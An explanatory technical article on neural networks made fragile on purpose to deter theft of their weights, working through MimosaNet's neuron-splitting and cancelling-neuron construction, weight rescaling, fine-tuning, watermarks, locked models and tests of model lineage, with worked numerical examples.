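# Neural networks built to work when copied and fail when their weights are edited

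## What a fragile model is meant to prevent

A fragile-by-design model is a neural network deliberately built to work normally as released but stop working when someone changes its weights, the numbers it learned in training. *MimosaNet* (Szentannai, Al-Afandi and Horváth, 2019) proposed the idea as a defence against theft. A company may spend heavily on data and training, then have to ship the network inside a phone or a camera, where strangers can copy it. An ordinary network still works after small edits to its weights, so someone who copies it can disguise the copy and keep using it. Those edits would break a fragile network, so only a recognisable copy would still work.

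### Weights, layers and loss

A network consists of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called a bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, x): positive totals pass through unchanged and negative ones become zero. Neurons sit in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. With an input x, weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, biases $b_1$ and $b_2$, and φ standing for ReLU, a small network computes

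$$f(x) = W_2\,\phi(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2.$$

Larger networks stack more layers. Large language models have billions of weights.

Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. It continues until the loss stops improving much. Training usually starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data end with very different weights and similar accuracy. Two networks with the same weights were therefore almost certainly not trained separately, and an owner can use the match as evidence of copying.

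### Why small edits usually do no harm

Szentannai and colleagues first tested an ordinary network with 32 neurons in each hidden layer. It recognised handwritten digits from the MNIST collection with 98.4% accuracy. They then added relative noise, which changes each weight by a random amount in proportion to its size. At 5% noise, the network's accuracy fell by at most 0.2 percentage points.

A network can tolerate modest disturbances in part because each neuron adds up many inputs, and independent random errors in a long sum partly cancel. A classifier also chooses whichever output is largest, so a modest disturbance can lower its confidence without changing its choice.

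Larger language models tolerate more random change to their weights. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) moved the weights of several models in random directions and found regions they call basins, within which benchmark scores stay the same and beyond which they collapse. They used absolute noise, which changes every weight by a random amount of the same typical size. For one model with seven billion weights, they concluded with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions did not change its score on a safety benchmark at a noise level of 0.01. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) found that some randomly perturbed copies of a language model even beat the original on a given task, and that the share of such copies rises with model size. The gains tended to be narrow, with losses on other tasks.

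None of this holds for every direction. Chen and colleagues also searched for the worst direction and found that a very short move along it destroyed all the abilities they tested. In *NNSplitter*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2023) altered 275 of the 11 million weights in an image classifier called ResNet-18. When they chose those weights carefully, accuracy on a ten-class task fell from 93% to 10%, which is no better than guessing. When they picked the same number of weights at random and still tuned the changes to do harm, accuracy stayed at 91%. So ordinary networks are already fragile in a few directions. The designer of a fragile model has to make it fragile in nearly all the directions a thief might take, including random ones.

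### The theft

A thief first needs the weights, which can be easy to get. *CoreLocker* (Wang, Ma and colleagues) cites a study of 1,468 mobile apps, 41% of which failed to protect their models from extraction. Zhou and colleagues describe the usual route, in which the thief downloads the app, decompiles it, extracts the model file and runs it on another device. Malware or an insider could also steal the weights.

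Next the thief alters the copy. Szentannai and colleagues list rescaling the weights, adding noise, fine-tuning (further training on new data) and distillation (training a new network to imitate the old one's outputs). The thief then publishes or sells the result as original work. An owner who suspects theft has to prove that the model was derived from theirs. In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) expect the owner to first compare the two models' behaviour from outside, then seek the suspect model's weights through legal channels.

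A dispute in 2024 resembled this scenario. Students at Stanford University released a model called Llama3-V. In a thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user called pzc163 accused them of copying MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model whose developers included researchers at Tsinghua University. Those developers posted the results of their own investigation in the same thread. Llama3-V ran on their code after they renamed its parameters. They also tested both models on 1,000 images of ancient characters written on bamboo, which their model had learned to read from unpublished data. The two models gave identical answers 87% of the time, while no other pair they compared agreed at all. A copy of their own model with noise added scored almost exactly like Llama3-V. The developers suggested, with a question mark, that Llama3-V was such a copy. Two of the students apologised and admitted failing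 to credit the Chinese researchers, according to Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024).

The case offers evidence both for and against the need for fragile models. A copy of an ordinary model clearly kept working after noise was added to its weights, which fragility would prevent. But the noise, if that is what it was, hid very little, because the copy could still be recognised by its behaviour.

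### How fragility forces exact copying

A fragile model protects only against alteration, by failing when someone edits its weights. It does not prevent copying. An exact copy runs as well as the original, and a thief can use it until someone inspects it. To protect against alteration, the model must meet two requirements.

An ordinary network has weights θ, and its owner releases a version with weights θ′. The released network must give the same outputs, so that f(x; θ′) = f(x; θ) for every input x, although some later methods require only roughly equal accuracy. The released network must also fail when its weights are edited. If a change δ would barely affect the ordinary network's performance, the network with weights θ′ + δ should perform near chance, or at least too badly to be useful.

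The difficulty of the second requirement depends on the edit. Noise is added without regard to its effect on the network, so the designer only needs to make typical random changes harmful. Quantization rounds every weight so that it can be stored with fewer bits, and pruning deletes the weights or neurons that seem to matter least. Model merging combines the weights of several fine-tuned models, usually by weighted addition, and can change them a lot in one step. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists all of these except noise, as well as fine-tuning, among the changes an attacker may make to a stolen model. Fine-tuning is probably the hardest to defend against because it adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, so if the first step breaks the network, later steps can repair it. Honest users also make most of these edits.

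If both requirements hold, the thief must keep the weights unchanged, so the owner can identify them. To do this, Szentannai and colleagues had in mind taking the average distance between corresponding weights in the two networks, which is zero for an exact copy.

A thief can still defeat a weight-by-weight comparison by shuffling the order of the neurons in a layer, moving each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights along with it. This function-preserving change leaves the output the same for every input, so even a perfectly fragile network survives it. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. Their simpler tests, which compare neurons position by position, correctly flagged all 69 related pairs among 21 language models, but shuffling the neurons after fine-tuning defeats these tests. Their sturdier test first works out which neurons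 in the two models correspond, and it still recognised related models. The owner of a fragile model therefore needs a test that matches neurons first.

Better matching also weakens the original case for fragility. One of the related models that Zhu and colleagues identified had gone through further training on 750 billion tokens (word fragments), over a third as much text as the base model had seen in the first place. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, tested noise directly. They added it to the embedding matrix, the table that turns tokens into numbers, of a language model with three billion weights:

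| Noise, relative to the typical weight in the matrix | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Match with the original (1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 54.1% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 53.7% | 0.99992 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 0.9993 |
| 1.0 | 26.0% | 0.992 |

Guessing would score 25%. The thief ruins this ordinary model long before the match fades. The experiment covers only noise in a single matrix, and Zhang and Goldstein concede that some combinations of function-preserving changes might escape their method. Still, the owner of a large language model in 2026 has much less need to force a thief to copy the model exactly than the owner of a small classifier had in 2019. Fragility still provides simpler evidence and, perhaps more important, keeps the thief from adapting a stolen copy to new work.

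The evidence is also unavailable while the thief keeps the weights on a private server and sells only the model's answers. Nor do fragile weights prevent distillation, in which someone uses a model's public interface to train a new network with its own weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three US agencies warned that six China-based AI firms had used large-scale distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The threat model for fragile networks is narrower and assumes a thief who has all the weights, knows the architecture and can edit anything. Zhou and colleagues assume much the same attacker, but add that the thief has little training data, since anyone with plenty could train a competing model and would have less reason to steal.

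### Watermarks and locks

A robust watermark is a hidden mark meant to survive a thief's edits to a model, so that the owner can still prove ownership. How well these marks survive varies a good deal. In the tests reported in *KinGuard* (2026), two rounds of fine-tuning completely erased an older mark called Chain&Hash, and merging with a mathematics model quickly erased it as well. The newer KinGuard mark remained detectable nearly 100% of the time after merging. Zhou and colleagues call watermarking passive protection, because the stolen model still works and the incentive to steal it remains. The same is true of a fragile model if the thief doesn't edit it.

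Fragile watermarks have a similar name but a different purpose. They are marks or sets of test inputs that reveal any change to a model while the model goes on working. A hospital could use one to check that nobody had tampered with its diagnostic network. It would not deter a thief from editing a stolen model, because the edited copy is still useful.

Locked models go further than either and are meant to prevent unauthorised use altogether. The owner releases a network that is already broken and gives legitimate users the means to repair it. NNSplitter alters some of the weights and keeps the information needed to restore them in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that other software cannot read. This secure memory holds only around 10 megabytes, so Zhou and colleagues alter a few influential weights whose original values are all close to one constant. The device then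 has to store only their positions and that constant, and it corrects the errors layer by layer as the network runs. CoreLocker withholds more weights, removing roughly the top 5% as ranked by measures of importance such as absolute size, and gives them to paying users as an access key. Without them, the accuracy of every model that Wang and colleagues tested fell to the level of guessing.

The secret can also be part of the input. The network in *Authority Backdoor* (2025) classifies images properly only when they carry a secret trigger pattern. Its accuracy is 94.13% for authorised users and 6.02% for everyone else. *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026) makes the user's key part of the calculation, so a thief who bypasses the login check still cannot restore correct outputs.

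All these schemes depend on keeping something secret, whereas Szentannai and colleagues wanted a network that its owner could share freely. Fine-tuning can also weaken a lock. Zhou and colleagues simulated an attacker who fine-tunes a locked classifier on a tenth of its training data, and accuracy rose from 11% to 49%, against 92% for the unlocked original. Legitimate updates can do more damage. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, a follow-up by much of the CoreLocker team, found that after updates, models locked with earlier methods still gave 76% to 93% accuracy to users without the key. They therefore confine every later update to the weights that make up the key, so the public part of the network never changes and stays useless by itself. On a task with 100 classes, an updated model without its key had an accuracy of 1.02%.

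## How two networks can compute the same function and differ in sensitivity

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that two networks can compute exactly the same function while one is far more sensitive to changes in its weights. Dinh and colleagues were responding to the increasingly popular idea that trained networks do well on new data because training ends in flat regions of the loss, where small weight changes matter little. They argued that a simple rewriting of the weights can turn a flat region into a sharp one without affecting how the network handles new data, so flatness by itself explains little. The same rewriting is the most obvious way to make a network fragile, but it only works against some kinds of edit.

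### Rescaling a neuron

If c is a positive number, relu(cz) equals c·relu(z). So one can multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weight w and bias b by c, divide its outgoing weight a by c, and get the same output for every input:

$$\frac{a}{c}\,\mathrm{relu}(cwx + cb) = a\,\mathrm{relu}(wx + b).$$

Suppose a network has a single neuron and computes y = 3·relu(2x + 1). At x = 1, the neuron's activation, meaning its value before the outgoing weight multiplies it, is 3, and the output is 9. Rescaling with c = 100 gives y = 0.03·relu(200x + 100). The output at x = 1 is still 9, but the activation is now 300. Adding 0.01 to the outgoing weight therefore changes the original network's output by 0.03 and the rescaled network's by 3.

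Curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends as the weights move, grows even faster. Suppose the loss is half the squared error and the correct answer at x = 1 is 9, so both networks fit it perfectly. The largest curvature is then the sum of the squared slopes of the output with respect to each weight. In the original network all three slopes are 3, so the sum is 27. In the rescaled network they are 0.03, 0.03 and 300, so the sum is about 90,000.

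Dinh and colleagues proved the general version for a network with one hidden layer. Let H be the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, with the incoming weights listed first and the outgoing weights after them. Rescaling turns it into

$$H' = \begin{bmatrix} c^{-1}I & 0 \\ 0 & cI \end{bmatrix} H \begin{bmatrix} c^{-1}I & 0 \\ 0 & cI \end{bmatrix}.$$

Unless H is zero, some choice of c makes the largest curvature arbitrarily large. The same is true of the trace of the Hessian, which is the total curvature over all directions. The trace matters more for a fragile model because it determines the average damage from small random noise.

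Ordinary networks already have a few very sharp directions, so a few would not be enough to make a network fail when its weights are edited. In deeper networks, rescaling can sharpen many directions at once. Dinh and colleagues showed that if the loss bends in r independent directions and the smallest layer has n weights, rescaling can make at least r − n directions as sharp as one likes. The rescaling divides the weights in all the other layers by some large number and multiplies the smallest layer's weights by enough to compensate. The network becomes more sensitive because noise of a fixed size does more damage to smaller weights.

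### Relative noise cancels the effect

All of this assumes absolute noise. If relative noise instead changes the neuron's incoming weight, bias and outgoing weight by random fractions $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$, the rescaled neuron computes

$$\frac{a}{c}(1+e_3)\,\mathrm{relu}\big(cw(1+e_1)x + cb(1+e_2)\big) = a(1+e_3)\,\mathrm{relu}\big(w(1+e_1)x + b(1+e_2)\big).$$

The c cancels out, so relative noise of any size causes exactly the same output error before and after rescaling. In the example, absolute noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 gives an output error of about 0.05 in the original network and 3.0 in the rescaled one, while 1% relative noise gives an error of about 0.11 in both.

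Those figures describe random noise. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, proved a matching result for the worst possible change. They made a measure of sharpness that rescaling does not affect by letting each weight move in proportion to its size. Their example rescales two weights from (1, 1) to (3, 1/3). If the network depends only on the product of the weights, adding 0.1 to the second weight raises the product by 0.1 in the first version and 0.3 in the rescaled one. Raising the second weight by 10% raises the product by 10% in both. The adjusted measure also better predicted how much worse a network would do on new data than on its training data, with a rank correlation of 0.64, against 0.17 for ordinary sharpness.

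*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) extends the invariance to modern image networks with normalization layers and self-attention. Rescaling these networks doesn't change how well they tolerate relative noise, so a designer who relies on rescaling alone can't expect a more complicated architecture to help against a thief who adds such noise.

### Cancelling neurons

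A designer can make a network sensitive to relative noise by adding large terms that cancel. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, describe groups of neurons whose incoming weights are identical and whose outgoing weights sum to zero. The neurons' contributions to the output cancel on every input, however large each one is.

Add two copies of relu(1000x + 1000) to the original example, with outgoing weights of +50 and −50:

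$$y = 3\,\mathrm{relu}(2x+1) + 50\,\mathrm{relu}(1000x+1000) - 50\,\mathrm{relu}(1000x+1000).$$

At x = 1 each copy has an activation of 2,000. They contribute +100,000 and −100,000, and the output is still 9.

Now put independent 1% noise on every weight and bias. In the original neuron, 1% of the incoming weight is 0.02, which the outgoing weight turns into an output error of 0.06. The bias adds an error of 0.03 in the same way. The outgoing weight itself moves by 0.03, and the activation of 3 turns that into 0.09. Independent errors combine by adding their squares, so the standard deviation is

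$$\sqrt{0.06^2 + 0.03^2 + 0.09^2} \approx 0.11.$$

In each added copy, 1% of the incoming weight is 10, which becomes an output error of 500. The bias contributes another 500. The outgoing weight moves by 0.5, which an activation of 2,000 turns into 1,000. The noise on one copy is independent of the noise on the other, so the errors don't cancel even though the contributions did:

$$\sqrt{2\,(500^2 + 500^2 + 1000^2)} \approx 1{,}700.$$

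The table compares the three networks, which all compute the same function.

| Network | Error from absolute noise of 0.01 | Error from 1% relative noise | Largest curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neuron | 0.05 | 0.11 | 27 |
| Rescaled by 100 | 3.0 | 0.11 | 90,000 |
| Original plus cancelling pair | 28 | 1,700 | 8,010,000 |

Relative noise of about 0.0006% gives the network with the cancelling pair a typical error of 1, while the original network needs about 9% for the same error. The noise does not have to be chosen carefully, because changing the six added numbers independently almost always spoils the cancellation. MimosaNet relies on cancelling neurons like these.

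The designer can also set the fragility to any level. Replacing ±50 with ±500 makes the error from relative noise ten times larger, and the output without noise stays the same at every value in between. A thief who finds the pair of neurons can recover the tolerant original by reducing both outgoing weights to zero together or by deleting the two neurons.

### Edits that the pair survives

Cancellation fails when the two copies change differently. If an edit applies the same rule to every weight, identical copies stay identical. Multiplying every weight and bias in the example by 1.01 makes the copies contribute +102,010 and −102,010, which still sum to zero. The output rises only from 9 to 9.18, entirely because of the original neuron. Rounding also preserves the cancellation, as long as it turns +50 and −50 into opposite numbers. So a network that 1% random noise would wreck can keep its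 cancellation under much coarser rounding.

A designer can avoid this by making the copies uneven. For example, three copies could have outgoing weights of 50.6, −25.3 and −25.3, which sum to zero. Rounded to whole numbers, the weights become 51, −25 and −25, which sum to 1, so at an activation of 2,000 the output is wrong by 2,000.

The network with the original pair has nine weights and biases, and the three smallest, 1, 2 and 3, determine its output. Pruning the smallest third removes them and leaves two neurons that cancel, so the network outputs zero for every input.

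Neurons can cancel one another without being exact copies. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the function-preserving changes available in networks with one hidden layer. Besides rescaling and cancelling groups, these include splitting one neuron into several copies whose combined contribution equals the original's. For ReLU, they also include groups whose members have opposite incoming weights. These groups are possible because relu(z) − relu(−z) equals z, a straight line that other neurons can cancel. A thief looking only for duplicate neurons would miss them. The catalogue may not be complete, since it does not cover changes that span several layers.

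The added neurons can probably be identified by their size. The squares of the original network's weights and biases sum to 14, and adding the pair raises the sum to about 4 million. Theiss and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, every neuron contributes something in the version of a network with the smallest sum of squares. Training that penalises large weights therefore doesn't favour a cancelling pair, so somebody has to add one.

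Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, reached a related conclusion for linear networks, which have no ReLU. They could rearrange the weights so that the hidden activity for a set of items traced the outline of an elephant, without changing the outputs. Requiring robustness to noise in the weights ruled out such arrangements, though requiring it for noise in the inputs did not. Tests that only check a model's outputs on given inputs therefore can't show whether the network tolerates changes to its weights.

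### One step of fine-tuning

Gradient descent disrupts a cancelling pair more than noise does, because it changes the weights in a coordinated way.

Let g be the slope of the loss with respect to the output, h the activation that both copies share, and η the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The gradient for either copy's outgoing weight is gh. It does not depend on whether that weight is currently +50 or −50, so one step changes both by the same amount:

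$$+50 \to +50 - \eta g h, \qquad -50 \to -50 - \eta g h.$$

The outgoing weights used to sum to zero and now sum to −2ηgh. Multiplying this sum by the activation h gives an output change of −2ηgh², whose size grows with the learning rate η times the square of the activation.

Suppose the thief wants the network to output 10 instead of 9 at x = 1. With half the squared error as the loss, g is −1. At a learning rate of 0.001, one update moves the original neuron's output to about 9.03, a small step toward 10. In the network with the pair, the same update changes the pair's outgoing weights to +52 and −48. The incoming weights and biases also move in opposite directions for the two copies, which raises the output a little more. The network's output rises to about 8,019.

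The next step starts from an error of about 8,000 and makes it far larger. With this loss, gradient descent on the example converges only if the learning rate is below roughly 2 divided by the curvature. That limit is about 0.07 for the original network and 0.00000025 with the pair.

A patient thief can still use the smaller learning rate. At half the limit, a single step moves each outgoing weight by 0.00025 and brings the output almost exactly to 10. The pair, which previously added nothing to the output, now adds 0.5(x + 1) for inputs above −1, which is a reasonable correction. But the original neuron learns about 300,000 times more slowly than it could have, and most of the weights in a large network would be slowed in the same way. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) relies on the same link between curvature and learning rate,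 but raises the curvature by enlarging singular values, the factors by which a weight matrix stretches its inputs.

The thief may also use a different optimizer. AdamW, a common choice for fine-tuning, divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a huge gradient does not cause a huge step. At a learning rate of 0.001, its first step would change each outgoing weight by about 0.001 and raise the output from 9 to about 13.2. That still overshoots the target of 10, but it is far below 8,019.

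Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, measured how much function-preserving changes affect gradients in real language and image models. Kim worked mostly with attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which tokens to draw information from. A head multiplies a query matrix by a key matrix, so scaling one by c and the other by 1/c leaves its output alone. After a step of plain gradient descent, to a first approximation, the product of the two matrices changes by

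$$-\eta\,(c^2 U + c^{-2} V),$$

where U and V are fixed by the original weights and gradients. This grows without limit as c gets very large or very small, unless the relevant gradient happens to be zero. So rescaling, which does nothing against relative noise, can still disrupt fine-tuning.

Across 66 tests on the attention layers of text classifiers, rescaling never changed a prediction, but it increased the change that one gradient step would make to the paired product by a factor of 10 to 23. AdamW's updates still depended on the scaling even when its internal state was carried over correctly. Rescaling also harmed pruning when gradients were used to decide which heads mattered. In the largest case, Kim pruned two versions of one sentiment classifier that had made identical predictions. Their lists of 22 heads to remove differed in only four places, yet one version ended with 95% accuracy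 and the other with 51%, close to chance.

A thief could easily undo rescaling with Kim's remedy, which rescales each pair of matrices until they are equally large. This restored identical pruning decisions in every test. Some compression tools already do something similar when they even out the ranges of weights in neighbouring layers.

Balancing helps much less against cancelling neurons. Balancing each copy in the example would reduce the largest curvature from 8 million to about 570,000, still about 21,000 times the original's. It would not reduce the error from relative noise, because the copies would still contribute +100,000 and −100,000.

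### How small a change can alter an output

The example is tiny, and nobody can work through a large network by hand like this. Several theorems relate the size of a weight change to its effect in networks of any size. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, give an exact formula for the smallest change to one layer that produces a chosen output. Let z be the layer's input for one example, W its weights, and δ the change needed in Wz. The smallest sufficient change to W is

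$$\Delta W = \frac{\delta z^\top}{\|z\|^2}, \qquad \text{with size} \quad \frac{\|\delta\|}{\|z\|}.$$

The formula requires the later layers to be invertible near the point in question, so that one can find the required δ. It implies that a layer receiving large activations needs only a small change.

Cancellation reduces the relative weight change needed to shift the output, while rescaling leaves it the same. To raise the original neuron's output by 1, its outgoing weight of 3 must change by 1/3, or 11%. After rescaling by 100, the outgoing weight is 0.03 and must change by 1/300, which is still 11%. With the cancelling pair, adding 0.00025 to each copy's outgoing weight is enough, a relative change of 0.0005%.

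Evans and Tanner checked the formula on a five-layer network that sorts points on a plane into four classes. For one point, the predicted smallest change that would alter its class ranged from 0.421 in the first layer down to 0.104 in the fourth. They then trained each layer separately to alter the class with as small a change as possible. Every successful attempt needed at least the predicted change, and the closest needed 0.110 against a predicted 0.104.

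For changes spread over many layers they offer a looser guarantee. Let γ be the margin, the gap between the score of the correct class and the next highest. If no weight change of size s can move the outputs by more than L times s, then altering the prediction requires a change of size at least

$$\|\Delta\theta\| \ge \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

The test used one image and a ResNet-18 deliberately trained to misclassify certain images after pruning. The guarantee covered the removal of up to 10% of the weights. The prediction changed at 17%, when the pruning was about 29 times larger than the guarantee allowed. The guarantee is cautious, but it could still fail because L was estimated from the network's slope at its current weights, and the slope can be steeper nearby.

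Other bounds add up absolute values. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) lets every weight in a layer change by up to a fixed amount, and multiplies the resulting errors by the absolute values of the weights in later layers. Rescaling the network makes this kind of bound worse, even if the edit is relative noise. In *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by multiplying together the weights along each path from an input or bias to an output. Rescaling leaves these products unchanged. If no weight changes sign, the output can change by at most the sum of the absolute changes in the products, times the largest input value or 1, whichever is greater.

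In the example, the original neuron has two paths with products of 6 and 3. The pair adds four more, two of +50,000 and two of −50,000. The most damaging pattern of 1% changes makes everything in the positive copy larger and everything in the negative copy smaller. The resulting error is about 4,000, exactly equal to the bound for that pattern. But if every weight rises by 1%, the bound is slightly higher, at about 4,020, while the true error is only 0.18, because the bound uses absolute values and so doesn't account for errors that cancel. If the copies are identical, the bound would also be far larger than the true error when every weight is rounded toward zero, a case where Gonon and colleagues can compute their bound with very little computation.

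These theorems also don't establish that nearly every change a thief might make is harmful, which the designer of a fragile model needs to know. Evans and Tanner's exact formula identifies one small change that alters an output, while the bounds guarantee that sufficiently small changes are harmless.

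## 2019: MimosaNet, the first network made fragile on purpose

MimosaNet makes a trained network fragile by adding neurons to it, without further training. Szentannai and colleagues in Budapest released the method in July 2019 and published it at a computing conference in 2020 under a new title. The name presumably comes from the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched.

The method covers fully connected networks, in which every neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. Most image networks are convolutional instead, and slide one small set of weights across the picture. Szentannai and colleagues concede this limitation, but argue that a convolutional network is a fully connected one with most of its weights at zero, and that many convolutional networks end in fully connected layers.

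To apply the method, the owner picks three consecutive layers and widens the middle one. The owner can change all the weights into and out of the middle layer, as long as the third layer still receives the same totals for any input. The owner can then repeat this on other layers.

### Splitting neurons

Neuron splitting replaces one neuron by several that together do the same work. It uses the same rule as rescaling, so the owner can choose a fraction α between 0 and 1 and replace a neuron with total z and outgoing weight a by two pieces:

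$$a\,\mathrm{relu}(z) = a\,\mathrm{relu}(\alpha z) + a\,\mathrm{relu}((1-\alpha)z).$$

With α = 1/4, the earlier neuron 3·relu(2x + 1) becomes 3·relu(0.5x + 0.25) + 3·relu(1.5x + 0.75). At x = 1, the two pieces contribute 2.25 and 6.75, so the output is still 9.

This split alone does not make the network more fragile. The error from 1% relative noise falls from 0.11 to 0.09, because the errors in the two pieces are independent and partly cancel. Szentannai and colleagues also worried that a thief would notice two neurons with identical outgoing weights.

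But the outgoing weights don't have to be identical. They can be any $p_1$ and $p_2$ for which $\alpha p_1 + (1-\alpha)p_2 = a$. In the example, they could be 3,000 and −996. The pieces then contribute +2,250 and −2,241 at x = 1, which still add up to 9, but 1% noise now causes a typical error of about 40. So a lopsided split already makes a network fragile, for much the same reason as a cancelling pair does.

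### Solving for the outgoing weights

Szentannai and colleagues choose all the outgoing weights in a layer together by solving a system of linear equations, Ap = c. Each column of the matrix A lists the incoming weights and the bias of one neuron in the widened layer. The vector p holds the unknown outgoing weights from those neurons to one neuron in the next layer. The vector c is computed from the original layer. It has one entry for each input, which is the sum of incoming weight times outgoing weight over all the original neurons, and a last entry, which is the same sum with biases in place of incoming weights. The owner solves one such system for every neuron in the next layer.

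For the split neuron above, the system is

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & 1.5 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} p_1 \\ p_2 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 6 \\ 3 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Both rows reduce to $p_1 + 3p_2 = 12$, which has infinitely many solutions, including the plain one, (3, 3), and the lopsided one, (3,000, −996).

A system like this has a solution only if c is a combination of A's columns. Szentannai and colleagues conclude that the layer must have at least one more neuron than it has inputs, or K ≥ N + 1 in their notation. This is stricter than necessary, because the original neurons' weights make up c, so exact pieces of those neurons can always reproduce c, however narrow the layer is. The paper's main experiment did not meet the condition, because the first hidden layer took in 784 pixel values and never had more than 56 neurons.

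The researchers look for solutions in which the weights differ in size by a factor of around a million. Their example is a tiny network with two inputs, two middle neurons and two outputs. Splitting adds two more middle neurons but no cancelling neurons. One of the resulting neurons has incoming weights of about 0.05 and −0.009 and outgoing weights of about 4,192 and −5,407.

They fed this network the input (7, 9) many times, with fresh 1% noise on the weights each time. The variances of the two outputs were 6.1 and 8.4 in the original network and 476 and 768 in the split one, so the typical error was about nine times as large. The printed weights do not match the claim that the two networks compute the same function. For this input, the original weights give (636, 52) and the split ones give about (1,299, −1,462), while rounding in the printed figures could explain a difference of no more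 than about 5.

### Cancelling neurons and the counting argument

Szentannai and colleagues thought that splitting neurons was not enough. A thief might recognise the pieces of a neuron by their biases, or train a new network to imitate the layer. So they also added pairs of neurons whose effects cancel out, which they call deceptive neurons.

An exact copy would be easy to spot, so they recommend splitting the cancelling neurons as well and giving them the same biases as real ones. The layer then consists of groups, each containing some real neurons and some fakes. They accept that a thief can pick out the groups, but claim that it is hard to tell the fakes from the real neurons inside a group. They call this problem "non-polynomial", meaning that the work grows faster than any fixed power of the number of neurons.

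Their argument counts combinations. Suppose a layer has R real neurons and F fakes. If it contains a single cancelling pair, a thief who tries every pair needs at most

$$\binom{R+F}{2}$$

attempts. If the owner has split the fakes into d further pieces, the thief has to find the right set of d + 2 neurons, and the number of candidate sets becomes

$$\binom{R+F}{d+2}.$$

The number of possible sets of fakes is largest when half the neurons in the layer are fake. A layer of 56 neurons, the widest in their experiments, contains 1,540 pairs but about 7.6 quadrillion sets of 28. A thief who doesn't know how many fakes there are would have to try sets of every size.

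The arithmetic is correct, but it covers only the work of testing sets of neurons one after another, and a thief doesn't have to search that way.

### Noise, further training and distillation on MNIST

The main experiments used the MNIST digit classifier with three hidden layers of 32 neurons and 98.4% accuracy. Szentannai and colleagues made fragile versions of it by adding 9, 18, 36 or 72 neurons, spread evenly over the hidden layers. Two thirds of the added neurons were cancelling neurons and the rest came from splitting, so even the smallest version had a cancelling pair and an extra piece in every hidden layer. Each reported figure is an average of 25 measurements.

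Relative noise of less than 1% cut the fragile networks' accuracy to 10%, the same as guessing among ten digits. The damage began at a noise level of around 10⁻⁷, and adding neurons made it worse. Szentannai and colleagues treat 10⁻⁷ as a ratio in the text but call it a percentage in a caption, which would make the noise a hundred times smaller. The ratio seems more likely, because the common 32-bit number format already rounds each weight by up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸ of its size. If the figure were a percentage, just storing the network in that format could harm it.

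For noise of 10⁻⁷ to matter, the cancelling contributions must be roughly ten million times larger than the gaps between the network's scores for different digits. That ratio is far higher than in the two-input example, which suggests that the cancelling neurons cause most of the network's fragility.

Szentannai and colleagues also continued training the fragile networks, with three optimizers and several step sizes. The results looked the same each time, with accuracy holding only while the weights stayed within an average distance of about 10⁻⁷ of where they started. The paper describes the training data as "original MNIST and randomly selected labels", which could mean two sets of runs or a single set with wrong labels. Wrong labels would eventually ruin an ordinary network too, but not after the weights had moved so little, so the finding is still evidence of fragility. It is weaker evidence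 that the networks would withstand a thief who keeps training for a long time, since the paper does not report whether accuracy ever came back.

The last test was distillation. They generated a million random inputs, recorded how the fragile network responded, and trained new networks (students) to reproduce what its hidden layers did. The table gives the best accuracy of students of different widths.

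| Neurons added to the fragile network | Student with 32 hidden neurons | 48 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 64% | 65% | 69% | 71% |
| 18 | 12% | 14% | 15% | 17% |
| 36 | 10% | 11% | 10% | 13% |
| 72 | 11% | 9% | 10% | 10% |

With 18 or more added neurons, the students did little better than guessing. Szentannai and colleagues explain that the cancelling neurons have activations about as large as the real ones, so a student's training is wasted on signals that cancel out. They give no result for students of the original network, so one can't tell how much of the shortfall at 9 neurons comes from the added neurons and how much from the difficulty of learning from random inputs.

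### Merging the groups

The counting argument fails because a thief doesn't need to tell the fake neurons from the real ones. This objection is an inference from the algebra, and no one has reported trying it on MimosaNet, but later papers support each part of it.

A ReLU neuron is off for some inputs and on for others. The boundary between the two is a point if there is one input, a line if there are two, and in general a flat surface called a hyperplane. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number does not move the boundary, so all the pieces of a split neuron share one. So do a cancelling neuron and its copy. And neurons that share a boundary and switch on in the same direction add up to a single neuron:

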